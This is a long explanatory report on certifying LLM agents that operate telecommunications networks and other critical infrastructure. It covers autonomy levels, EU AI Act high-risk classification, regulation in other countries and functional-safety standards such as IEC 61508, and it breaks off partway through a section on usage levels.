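# Certifying LLM agents that operate critical infrastructure

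## What an infrastructure agent does, and what a certificate would have to show

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text in response to a prompt. An LLM agent is software that uses such a model to plan steps and carry them out through tools, such as a database query or a command to a router. Telecommunications operators have begun using LLM agents to help run their networks. Pearce (2026) says in *Autonomous networks are one thing* that the agents now in use analyse network data, find faults and recommend actions, and that the industry's longer-term aim is for them to decide and act without people.

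Certification is a formal statement by a responsible body that a system meets specified requirements, based on evidence it has examined. When an agent only recommends changes to the network, an engineer decides whether to make them and is responsible for that decision. Once the agent makes changes on its own, somebody has to explain why that is acceptable and what evidence supports it.

### One congested link

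Data from a 5G phone cross several networks that an operator runs as one. The phone exchanges radio signals with a base station. The base stations and the software that controls them make up the radio access network. The transport network, made up of fibre links and routers, carries the data to the core, a set of programs that check each subscriber's identity, track connections and pass traffic to external networks. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth domain, the edge, where applications run on computers close to the users, and a management layer above all four, where software coordinates services from end to end. Engineers monitor the whole system from a network operations centre.

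Suppose a transport link can carry 100 gigabits per second and its traffic has climbed to 96. Video calls stutter, and a dozen devices send alarms to the operations centre at once.

The agent starts by reading the alarms. *Large language models for optical network O&M* (2026) describes an agent that turns raw alarm logs into a short record (name, severity, source, time) and passes it to a root-cause tool, which in one example traced the alarms to a broken fibre. In the example here, one full link caused the dozen alarms. The agent then queries the topology, the map of what connects to what, and finds a second route to the core with 55 of its 100 gigabits in use. It proposes moving 30 gigabits to that route, which would leave 66 on the first link and 85 on the second.

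To apply the change, the agent needs write access, which is permission to change a system's settings as well as read its data. *6G Needs Agents* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) proposes a design in which the model's output reaches the network only as a structured call to a standard control interface, and the system logs every call. A controller then changes the routes, and the agent reads the traffic figures again to see whether the congestion has cleared.

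An agent on a testbed already does a job much like this one. In *AGORA* (2026), the agent receives a request in plain language, queries measurements with one tool, and uses another to change where the core sends its traffic. It does this to save energy, but the steps are the same.

The position paper *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) argues for using a language model because a fault that shows up in a radio cell may start in a routing loop far upstream, where a model that sees only radio data cannot find it and a rule written for known faults does not apply. An agent with a view of every domain can form a guess, test it, reroute the traffic and book a repair. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) are more reserved in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*. They point out that where engineers already know how faults spread through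 a network, a graph of those dependencies can locate the cause with fewer resources, and its reasoning is easier to inspect. They would have the LLM consult such a graph rather than replace it.

In the same example, suppose the second route is also the standby for a third link, which carries 25 gigabits. The reroute looks successful as long as nothing else breaks. But if the third link fails, its traffic moves to a route that already carries 85 gigabits, and the total of 110 exceeds that route's capacity. The agent would have cleared the alarm and passed every check on the first link, but left the network weaker than before. This kind of error should worry a certifier more than a garbled command, which a router would reject.

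### Advising, asking and acting

An agent can do the congested-link job in three ways. It can advise, leaving an engineer to read the proposal and type the commands. It can act after approval, preparing commands that the system holds until a person agrees. Or it can work in a closed loop, observing, deciding and acting without a person approving each step. Bilal and colleagues describe any such arrangement by the tools the agent may use to read, those it may use to write, and the gates it cannot bypass.

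TM Forum, an association of telecommunications operators and suppliers, grades networks from 0 to 5 according to which activities people still perform. The level names and division of work in the table below come from its *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024). The last column applies each level to the congested link.

| Level | Name | Who decides | Who executes | The congested link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
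| 0 | Manual operation | People | People | Engineers see the load on a screen and do the rest by hand |
| 1 | Assisted operation | People | Both | An engineer starts a prepared script |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | People | System | A fixed rule moves traffic when the load passes a threshold |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Both | System | Software adapts routes within one domain, under policies that people can reprogram |
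| 4 | High autonomy | System | System | Software predicts the congestion and reroutes across several domains |
| 5 | Full autonomy | System | System | The same holds for every service and every domain |

The levels do not correspond exactly to the three ways of working. The fixed rule at Level 2 already runs in a closed loop, though TM Forum credits the decision to people, presumably because people wrote the rule. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the delegation of control separately from the quality of the reasoning. On its scale, B4, Google's traffic-engineering controller, ranks above an LLM assistant that drafts configuration changes, because B4 optimises for explicit goals and carries out the result within a limited scope, while the assistant cannot commit any changes despite drawing on far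 richer knowledge. Network operators have let software act alone for years, but an LLM makes decisions by rules that nobody wrote down.

Most operators are between Levels 2 and 3, according to a March 2026 TM Forum report summarised in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. About 21% of TM Forum's survey respondents put their company at Level 3 or above. Accenture, a consulting firm, found 79% of operators still at Level 0 or 1. Such a wide gap suggests that the levels leave a good deal to the assessor's judgement. Orange, the French operator, plans to move up the levels in steps. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), its vice-president Philippe Ensarguet describes a path from assisting people, to recommending, to acting within set boundaries, and only later to coordinating across domains, with operators earning trust at each step.

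Published evidence also becomes scarcer as agents take on more control. Bilal and colleagues found 13 LLM systems for network and IT operations with a reported evaluation. One was a read-only assistant, seven analysed faults with tools, and five drafted changes or carried them out within narrow limits. None showed broad closed-loop control with independent assurance, and none was tested on the whole chain of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback (undoing a change that went wrong). Some companies run agents that they describe only in product documents, or not at all, so the count reflects public evidence more than actual use.

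### Plants, grids and physical harm

Owners of power grids, waterworks and factories sort their systems with the Purdue model. Its levels rise with distance from the physical machinery, whereas TM Forum levels rise as people do less of the work. The model covers operational technology (OT), meaning the computer systems that monitor and control physical processes, and the office computers around it. In a waterworks, the sensors and pumps are at Level 0, the local controllers that keep a pump at its set speed are at Level 1, and the control-room software for a single process is at Level 2. Level 3 contains the systems that supervise the whole site, including the store of past measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks.

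*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published in December 2025 by CISA, the American cyber agency, and its counterparts in six other countries, describes where AI is used across these levels. It places predictive models, which estimate for instance when a pump will need repair, mostly at Levels 0 to 3. It places LLMs typically at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This is a description of common practice and not a rule, but it means that several layers of ordinary control equipment usually sit between an LLM and a valve.

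Telecommunications researchers are already building agents whose decisions take effect on the network. In *An LLM-Driven Traffic-Control xApp for Dynamic 5G RAN Intents* (2026), the model chooses how a base station sorts, delays and limits traffic, and the base station enforces the choice. The design also includes a policy validator that is separate from the model.

CISA and its partners use "safety" to mean functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Their examples are dams, chemical dosing and road traffic, where a wrong command can injure people directly. A wrong route in a telephone network can harm people indirectly, when a caller cannot reach an ambulance or when a hospital or grid operator loses a connection it relies on.

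Certification is especially hard when a system has no safe state to fall back on. A plant engineer can list a boiler's dangerous states in advance and can usually make it safe by switching it off. A telephone network has no equivalent safe state, because switching it off cuts off emergency calls. Power grids fall somewhere in between. Disconnecting a faulty line protects people and equipment, but enough disconnections cause a blackout.

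### What a certificate asserts

A body that certifies an agent relies on a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The provider may sometimes carry out the assessment itself, but in other cases an outside body must do it.

The evidence needs to support a structured argument, called a safety case, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For the congested link, the main claim might be that the agent's reroutes will not cut off emergency calls. This would depend on narrower claims that the agent does not fill standby routes, that a separate check refuses any command that would fill them, and that engineers can undo a reroute within a minute. Each narrower claim needs its own tests, and the main claim also depends on the list being complete. If nobody thought of standby routes, no amount of testing the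 other claims would make up for the omission.

The "stated setting" is called an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which a system has been shown to work and is allowed to act. The term comes from automated driving, where it covers conditions such as road type and weather. For the agent, the domain might be the transport network of one region, with no maintenance under way and enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any one link. Outside those conditions the agent must stop and hand the job to an engineer, so something must reliably detect when the conditions no longer hold.

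The industry already issues certificates for automation. TM Forum presented 37 of them in November 2025 for progress toward Level 4, Fierce Network reports. These certificates cover how much of the work a network does without people, not whether it does that work safely. Zhang and colleagues call the degree of automation "an unreliable proxy" for whether a system should be trusted to change a network. TM Forum found its evaluation tool too subjective and too general, and is revising it.

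### Three properties that trouble a certifier

**Varying output.** The engineers who build LLMs usually add randomness, as CISA and its partners note, so the same alarms can lead to one reroute today and a different one tomorrow. Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein, in *Symbiotic agents*, argue that better models will not cure this: a program that picks its next word partly by chance cannot come with a fixed limit on its error. Their remedy is to take the arithmetic away from the model. In one of their designs, a simple controller sets a service's share of radio capacity by the rule

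new share = current share + K × (target data rate − current data rate)

and the LLM adjusts only K, which governs how strongly the controller reacts. On a 5G testbed, pairing LLMs with conventional algorithms in this way cut decision errors by up to five times compared with LLMs alone. A badly chosen K can still make a controller overshoot, so the model's variation does not vanish from the result. And the lack of a fixed limit need not be fatal. Nobody can prove that a particular relay will open when it should, either; engineers accept it because relays of its type rarely fail. For an agent, somebody would have to measure that rate.

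**Open-ended action sequences.** *From Automated to Autonomous* (2026) compares an agent for core-network faults with a conventional decision tree, which tests whether a device responds, then whether its software is running, then its links. An inspector can check every branch of such a tree, but an agent has no tree to check. In *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark for network configuration, one successful run on four routers takes 19 turns. Partway through, the agent finds that it has met one routing goal but not another, because a router is still using its direct link, and it has to work out what to do next. Even with only ten possible commands per turn, there would be 10¹⁹ possible sequences of 19 turns, and real commands have many more variants. An inspector would also have to check the states along the way, because, as Bilal and colleagues point out, changes made in the wrong order can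 leave a network unsafe before it reaches a correct final state. An operator can reduce the number of possible sequences by giving the agent few tools, as in *AGORA*, which has two, but this also limits what the agent can do.

An operator that rents its LLM depends on a supplier that releases new versions and retires old ones. But the tests behind a certificate cover one particular combination of model, instructions, tools and checks. Bilal and colleagues argue that a result should be attributed to that whole combination unless an experiment has isolated the model's contribution. So when the supplier changes the model, nobody can tell how much of the old evidence still applies without new tests. An operator that runs a model on its own computers can keep using the same version, but it then forgoes later improvements.

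### The kinds of evidence

- **Statistical theory:** how many trials without a failure it takes to support a claimed failure rate.
- **Benchmarks and red-team tests:** how often the agent fails at set tasks, or when testers try to mislead it.
- **Pre-execution checks:** how many harmful commands a separate test stops before they reach the network.
- **Simulation:** how the agent performs on a digital twin, a software model of one real network that its data keep up to date.
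- **Live trials:** how its proposals look in shadow mode, on live data but not carried out, and then its actions in a staged rollout that starts small.
- **Incident records:** what has gone wrong in real networks, and with agents elsewhere.
- **Audits:** what an outside examiner finds in the operator's logs, procedures and handling of model changes.

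## What regulators require before an agent goes into service

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, comes closer than most laws to requiring evidence about an infrastructure agent before it goes into service. Its strictest requirements apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes running critical infrastructure.

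Those duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products. The lawmakers explained that the technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

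Some agents may stay exempt for longer. Once a supplier has lawfully put one unit of a type and model on the market before the cut-off, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it changes the design significantly. This gives suppliers a reason to launch early. For an LLM agent the exemption could be short, since the supplier will eventually want to replace the underlying model. A new model looks like a significant change, though a supplier could argue otherwise if the tools and limits stay the same.

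### Three conditions

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how to apply the list. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but none had appeared by early December. The draft predates the July amendment.

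Under the draft, an AI system used in infrastructure is high-risk if it meets three conditions at once. It must be a safety component. It must serve in the management and operation of digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. And the organisation using it must be a critical entity, meaning one that a national government has designated under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022. (The draft announces two conditions and brings in the critical-entity requirement a few pages later.)

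Telecommunications counts as digital infrastructure because the directive's essential services include public communications networks and the services that run on them. Governments decide which individual operators are critical entities, and the directive gave them until 17 July 2026 to do so. It requires them to weigh how many people use the service, how far other sectors depend on it, the operator's market share and what alternatives exist. A national mobile operator is an obvious candidate, but a small rural one may not qualify, in which case the same agent doing the same job would be high-risk at the national operator and not at the rural one.

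A supplier may not know whether its customer is a designated operator, because the European Commission does not expect operators to reveal their designation. The Commission suggests two voluntary remedies: suppliers can build to the high-risk requirements anyway, or a designated operator can demand compliance in its purchase contract without explaining why.

Telecommunications equipment will rarely become high-risk through the product route. Base stations are regulated as radio equipment, but under the July amendment, an outside assessment does not count toward high-risk status if a product needs it only because it uses radio spectrum or might cause interference.

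### What counts as a safety component

A component meets the Act's definition if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property, whatever the provider intended. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the second criterion can cover systems that at first sight have nothing to do with safety.

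The European Commission uses a household gas appliance to illustrate what counts as a safety component. AI that tunes combustion to save gas is a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion, even though it has no safety purpose. AI that only schedules heating around a family's habits is not, because its failure would leave the house cold or increase the bill. The Commission interprets "endangers" as increasing a hazard, and its examples of failure include wrong outputs, delays and gradual drift. It excludes financial loss, inconvenience and minor degradation of service, and requires more than a theoretical possibility of harm.

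The July amendment kept both tests but tried to limit their reach. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation and a few similar purposes. Article 6(1b) then brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Labelling an agent an optimiser therefore addresses the purpose test but not the failure test. Article 6(1b) does not mention property, although the definition does, so the status of an optimiser that could damage only equipment is unclear.

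### The Commission's examples

The draft gives one high-risk example for digital infrastructure, an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. It lists several uses that are not high-risk: managing trouble tickets (the records of reported faults), optimising the network, helping engineers use a maintenance guide, and predicting load. The agent that cleared the congested link does something close to most of these, so on a quick reading it appears not to be high-risk.

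The examples for other sectors make the line harder to find. The table sets some of them side by side.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud centre | Handling trouble tickets, optimising the network, predicting load |
| Electricity | Spotting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Spotting anomalies in grid data for an operator to check |
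| Electricity | Guarding the perimeter with cameras, radar and drones | Warning the control centre of a coming outage |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing the signals |
| Water and gas | Sensing pressure in drinking-water pipes | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |

The two anomaly detectors are nearly the same product. Both look for unusual patterns in data from a working grid and report their findings to a person. The high-risk one supports decisions about critical functions, while the other "exists to enrich the decision-making process", according to the European Commission's web page *Critical Infrastructure*, which repeats the draft's examples. But a control room that buys an anomaly detector will presumably use it for both purposes, and a supplier could change its product's classification by describing the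 product differently in its marketing material.

The European Commission's reasoning about outage warnings also overlooks that operators come to rely on them, and a missed warning could leave operators unprepared. The Commission argues that a false warning creates no outage and that the warning is only one precaution among several, but its own general chapter lists false negatives among the failures that matter. In another example, it concedes that bad forecasts of grid imbalance could affect the grid's stability and so the electricity supply, yet it leaves the forecasting system out because it sees no direct link to the harm.

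The road examples are easier to follow because they distinguish software that changes a system from software that only reads its data. The rules cover software that changes the traffic lights but not software that only studies the traffic. If the same distinction applied to telecommunications, an agent with write access would be covered.

### A core network that carries emergency calls

Suppose a designated operator gives an agent write access to its core network, and the supplier sold the agent as a way to use capacity better. The agent then applies a change that leaves phones connected to the network but unable to set up calls, including emergency calls. The agent meets the sector and critical-entity conditions but fails the purpose test, so whether it is high-risk depends on the failure test.

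There is a good argument that a failure blocking emergency calls meets the test in Article 6(1b), which requires only that the failure would endanger health and safety. Somebody having a heart attack is in more danger if they cannot call an ambulance. The European Commission counts a failure that "prevents a protective response" as endangerment, and its road chapter classes a traffic-control system as high-risk partly because a malfunction could hold up ambulances. It is hard to see why a failure that stops people from calling an ambulance should be treated differently.

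The draft's infrastructure chapter, however, is much narrower than the Act. The European Commission would classify an AI system as a safety component "only if" it performs one of six safety functions, and the failure test is not among them. Most of the six detect, prevent or limit physical harm by directly protecting the infrastructure's physical integrity, but a core can drop every call and still be physically intact. The Commission also asks assessors to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, and a phone can often place an emergency call over a rival's network, although it may not try if it still sees its own operator's signal. Annex III also has a separate entry for AI that classifies emergency calls or dispatches help, so lawmakers had emergency calls in mind but wrote no entry for the network that carries them.

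The Act's definition of a safety component is also hard to apply to a national telephone network. The definition covers part of "a product or of an AI system", and the network is not obviously either. The Commission does not address this and refers to components in critical infrastructure.

The failure test probably covers the agent. The Act takes precedence over the Commission's non-binding guidelines, and Parliament and the Council restated the failure test in July, after the Commission had published its narrower reading. The Commission also says the infrastructure entry aims to prevent failures that endanger life and health on a large scale, and a nationwide loss of emergency calls fits that description. But an authority that applied the draft guidelines literally would reach the opposite conclusion. A cautious supplier will therefore prepare for the high-risk duties, though a supplier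 in a hurry could cite the draft as grounds for not doing so.

The draft handles the standby-route error from the congested-link example even less well. Nobody loses service until another link breaks, so the error's connection to any harm looks indirect, even though the agent has used up the backup that an assessor might count in its favour.

### Keeping an engineer in the loop

According to the European Commission, having an engineer approve each change does not take an agent out of the high-risk class. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which a person's involvement does not change. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight cannot also exempt them. Whether an agent advises, asks for approval or acts on its own matters greatly to the operations centre but has no direct effect on the agent's legal class.

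An agent's autonomy can indirectly affect whether the EU AI Act classifies it as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work for an assessment that someone else makes, or improves work that a person has already finished. An agent that turns alarm logs into tidy records might qualify. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system before launch. The Commission also excludes the outage-warning system partly because it does not act by itself, which is hard to reconcile with the general rule that autonomy does not directly affect classification.

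Splitting the work among several agents does not avoid the high-risk classification either. Suppose an operator uses one agent to read alarms, one to find the cause, one to plan the reroute and one to send the commands. Under the draft, the four count as one system if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A separate procedural tool can stay outside that system only if its output does not materially shape the decision. The alarm reader would probably count as part of the system, because the other three agents depend on its output. The rule also makes sense for certification, because each agent could pass its own tests and a miscommunication between the planner and the sender could still cause a regional outage.

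### What a high-risk provider must do

Most of the work falls on the provider, which is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. For the congested-link agent, the Act's requirements come to roughly this:

1. The provider describes the intended purpose, including the setting and conditions of use. Every later test refers back to this description.
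2. It identifies the known and foreseeable risks, reduces them, and tests the agent against metrics and probability thresholds that it has fixed in advance.
3. If it trains a model, it checks that the data for training, validation and testing are relevant and representative.
4. It builds in automatic logs, so that somebody can trace which alarm led to which reroute.
5. It writes instructions that state the agent's accuracy and known limits, and designs the agent so that people can understand, override and stop it.
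6. It shows that the agent is accurate and robust enough for its purpose and can withstand attacks.
7. It sets up a quality management system, which covers matters such as how it handles changes, and collects the evidence in a technical file.
8. It carries out the conformity assessment, signs a declaration, applies the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules) and registers the system with the national authorities.
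9. After launch, it monitors the agent and reports serious incidents. It has at most two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The list covers much of what a safety case would need, but the Act sets no numerical thresholds. The provider decides how many failed reroutes are acceptable and how many trials are enough to show that the agent meets that limit. Harmonised standards may eventually restrict these choices.

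For infrastructure, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Article 43(2) requires it to use internal control, which means comparing its own quality system, technical file and design process with the requirements. No notified body, the EU's name for a government-approved outside assessor, takes part. The amending regulation is consistent with this reading, since the European Parliament and Council included only biometric systems from Annex III in the specialisms for notified bodies. The provider also awards the mark that the agent needs to go into service. An authority can ask for the technical file later and act on what it finds.

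An agent's operator may also be its provider. A telecommunications company becomes the provider if it builds an agent on a rented LLM and runs it under its own name, and so does a company that buys a general-purpose assistant and gives it a high-risk job. The assistant's original supplier must then hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use may be enough to remove that duty, and the operator would then have to certify an assistant whose weaknesses it can discover only by experiment.

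Two other rules soften this. A company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The European Commission also would not accept a small-print disclaimer that excludes a use the company's own advertising promotes. An operator would still benefit from settling the question before signing the contract.

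### Outside the European Union

American regulators focus mostly on what happens after a failure. Under outage rules that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted in 2004, an operator had two hours to notify the agency of a large outage. For most services, that meant one that lasted at least 30 minutes and affected at least 900,000 user-minutes (for example, 30,000 users for 30 minutes). These rules apply based on the outage's size, regardless of who or what caused it.

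The FCC does require companies that carry 911 calls to have an officer certify each year that they have taken reasonable measures to provide physically separate circuits, backup power and network monitoring. It adopted this requirement in 2013, after a storm had cut off 911 centres in several states. An agent could make the certificate inaccurate without breaking any rule about AI. For example, an officer might certify in the autumn that two circuits take separate paths, and the agent might move one onto the same path as the other that winter to relieve congestion.

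NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for the North American power grid, requires the organisations that balance and control the grid to staff their real-time desks with operators who have passed a NERC examination. Operators must keep up their training to stay certified. An agent could easily advise a certified operator under these standards, but an agent that replaced the operator would leave the desk without the certified person they require. The grid therefore has a formal test of competence for whoever makes the decisions, which telecommunications lacks. However, the examination is for humans, and passing it would show little about how an LLM behaves after many shifts in service.

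The White House issued an executive order on AI in 2026 that bears on infrastructure. *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* (Orton, 2026) discusses the order's likely effect on cybersecurity, funding and security standards for essential services. Protecting against attackers is a different problem from preventing mistakes by an operator's own agent, although a hijacked agent would pose both problems.

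Britain also relies on a general duty. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 obliges operators to take appropriate measures against anything that compromises the availability or functioning of their networks, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can inspect and fine them. In 2024 Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million over a 2023 failure of the emergency-call service, in which nearly 14,000 call attempts did not get through. An operator planning to use an agent would have to judge whether Ofcom would later consider its precautions adequate.

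Singapore's Cybersecurity Act of 2018 requires owners of critical computer systems to assess their risks every year and commission an audit at least every two years. In January 2026 its government added a voluntary framework for AI agents, which recommends limiting an agent's tools and access before deployment. China requires an access permit before equipment that connects to the public telephone network can be used, but a permit for a router does not determine whether an agent should be allowed to configure it. China's 2021 rules for critical information infrastructure also require yearly security checks and a government review of purchases that might affect national security.

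### Approval first, or answering afterwards

Nuclear power and aviation both require approval before operation and regulate later changes. A company needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation to operate a British nuclear site. Under a standard licence condition, the company must classify every modification by its importance for safety, and the regulator can require its consent before work starts on the important ones. An aircraft design needs a certificate before the aircraft carries passengers, and the aviation authority generally has to approve major changes to the design.

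The AI Act leaves both of these regimes in place. The European Commission excludes AI inside nuclear plants from the Act's infrastructure entry, but not AI in the plants' ordinary electrical parts. For aviation, the Act's requirements are to be added to the sector's own rules without interfering with its existing authorities and assessments. Sectors that already had an outside examiner therefore keep one, while telecommunications, which had none, relies on self-assessment.

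The difference is due partly to history and partly to the work itself. There are few reactors, their designs change slowly, and operators can shut them down while somebody studies a problem. A large telephone network changes constantly and has to stay on, so no regulator could approve each reroute. The regulator only needs to decide whether an agent may make reroutes at all.

The main reason to approve that permission in advance is that a fine two years later cannot undo the harm to someone whose call failed. Advance approval can also catch hidden errors. If operators' duties begin only after an outage, they learn only about mistakes that cause outages, and an agent that fills standby routes unnoticed may produce months of excellent figures before causing one. An examiner who asked about standby capacity beforehand could find the problem in an afternoon.

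*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a December paper for the Carnegie Endowment, warns that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created security problems they still struggle with. As AI takes over from staff, fewer people will be able to step in or reverse course. AI also depends on the power, water and telecommunications that it helps to run, so an operator whose repair agent runs in a distant data centre could lose it in the very outage it is needed to fix. The paper therefore calls for resilience measures now, before they become too expensive to add. This is a strong argument for acting early but a weaker one for licensing, since an operator can keep trained staff and a manual fallback without anybody's permission, and the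 paper addresses companies as well as governments.

The argument against prior approval is that it would slow useful automation, perhaps to a standstill. If a review took nine months and the supplier retired each model after twelve, an operator could use an approved agent for only three months before starting again. Meanwhile, engineers would keep clearing faults by hand, and their delays and typing errors also cause lost calls. The EU's experience partly supports this argument. The European Parliament and Council postponed the duties by sixteen months after finding compliance more burdensome than expected, even though the rules let infrastructure providers assess themselves. But they blamed missing standards and unfinished institutions. That is evidence against setting a deadline before anyone has agreed what to test, and it would count much less against an approval scheme whose tests already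 existed.

Regulators could reduce the delay by basing the level of approval on the importance of the change, as the British nuclear condition suggests. An operator might be free to let an agent move traffic within limits that a regulator had accepted, but need consent before giving it write access to the functions that set up emergency calls. A new model version would count as minor or major depending on what the agent could do with it. The weakness is that the operator would classify its own changes and have a strong incentive to call them minor.

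## What the technical standards ask for

The AI Act leaves providers to set their own limits on failures. Engineers who build protection systems for chemical plants, machinery and cars instead work to numerical limits that standards bodies publish. Most of these limits originate in IEC 61508, a functional safety standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The edition in force dates from 2010. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition, keeps the same basic method.

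### From a hazard to a failure rate

The work begins with a hazard analysis. A team lists the ways the equipment could hurt people or the environment, including through foreseeable misuse and deliberate interference, and estimates how likely and severe each is. Where the risk is too high, the team can add a safety function, which brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specific hazardous event is about to occur. In a simple example from slides by NTNU (2024), a Norwegian university, sensors measure the pressure in a vessel, and a controller operates a shutdown valve if the pressure gets too high.

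The analysis also determines how reliable the safety function must be. Suppose the vessel's ordinary controls let the pressure run too high once every ten years, and the owner will tolerate a burst once every 5,000 years. The safety function may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed.

The IEC groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). If a function has to act more than once a year, or continuously, the level sets a range of dangerous failures per hour. If it has to act less often, as with the pressure vessel, the level sets a range for the chance that it fails when needed, and one in 500 falls within SIL 2. The third column below restates the hourly rates in plain form, as in the documentation of Pepperl+Fuchs, an industrial sensor maker.

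| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At most one failure in | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours (11 years) | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours (114 years) | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours (1,140 years) | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours (11,400 years) | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

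IEC accepts no target below 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for a single system, which it regards as the limit of what complex electronics can currently achieve. Even SIL 1, the lowest level, is demanding for an agent. If an agent made ten routing changes an hour and nothing caught its mistakes, it would meet SIL 1 only if fewer than one change in a million was dangerous.

Nobody can watch a controller for 11,400 years, so engineers need another way to support these figures. For hardware, they can count how often parts of the same type wear out or break. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and it fails again whenever the same conditions return. IEC concedes that nobody can generally put a probability on such failures, but it lets a developer who has met all the standard's requirements for a level claim that level's failure rate.

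The failure rate that a developer claims for software depends largely on how people wrote and checked it. This works reasonably well when people write the software line by line. But a language model gets its behaviour from training, so most of the steps the standards prescribe can't be applied to it.

### Why the software methods do not fit

Under IEC 61508, developers specify what the software must do, design it, write it in modules, test each module and then the whole, and control every later change. They also record which code meets each safety requirement and which test confirms this. In January 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that examines how far this process suits AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the report's text unchanged.

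When developers train a model, their choice of data takes the place of a written specification, so there are no individual requirements to check each behaviour against. TR 5469 uses the example of a car that must detect every pedestrian on the road. The goal is easy to write down, but it is hard to list everything that counts as a pedestrian, and the list might omit a person in a wheelchair. "Do not weaken the network" has the same problem, because it is hard to list everything that would weaken the network.

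Some goals can be made precise, though. ISO and IEC point to existing standards for person-detecting sensors, which define detection as a certain number of pixels or measurements within a tolerance. Engineers can trace that requirement whatever technology the sensor uses. Because link capacity can be measured, an operator could similarly require that no reroute leave a standby link without room for the traffic it protects.

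In ordinary software, a developer would write the rule about standby routes as a few lines of code that an inspector could read. With an LLM, the operator can put the rule into the model's instructions, but no identifiable part of the model corresponds to it. Developers also cannot change one behaviour in isolation. TR 5469 warns that training data added to reduce one risk can disturb the measures against others, so retraining a model to respect standby routes might make it worse at reading alarms.

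Testers of conventional software often measure how much of the code their tests have run. This is useful because different branches handle different situations. A typical LLM runs the same code and performs the same kind of arithmetic whatever the question. A single test might therefore run nearly every line and show almost nothing about how the agent would handle even a similar task.

Removing the randomness from the model's output would let an engineer reproduce a failure, because the same alarms in the same words would produce the same answer. It would help less with predicting new answers, since real alarm logs hardly ever repeat exactly. TR 5469 notes that an AI system's output can look random even when its algorithm is not, because nobody can foresee how it will respond to each new situation.

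The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has a short entry that recommends against using AI above safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to correct faults, which is similar to what a network-repair agent does. Developers can depart from the recommendation if they justify the choice to the assessor. The Analog Devices blog post *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* summarises the entry more broadly, as a recommendation against using AI above SIL 1. IEC is reviewing the entry.

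### Keeping the model out of the safety function

TR 5469 sorts AI into three classes by how well established safety methods work on it. Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs extra methods to reduce risk sufficiently, and developers can identify them. No suitable methods are known for Class III. Deep-learning models, including LLMs, are more likely to belong to Class II or III. The ordinary software that runs a model can be Class I, so an assessor might approve that software but have no basis for approving the model's outputs.

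ISO and IEC combine these classes with usage levels, which describe how close the AI is to the safety function. The table applies the levels to a telephone network whose safety function is a check that blocks any change that would endanger emergency calls.

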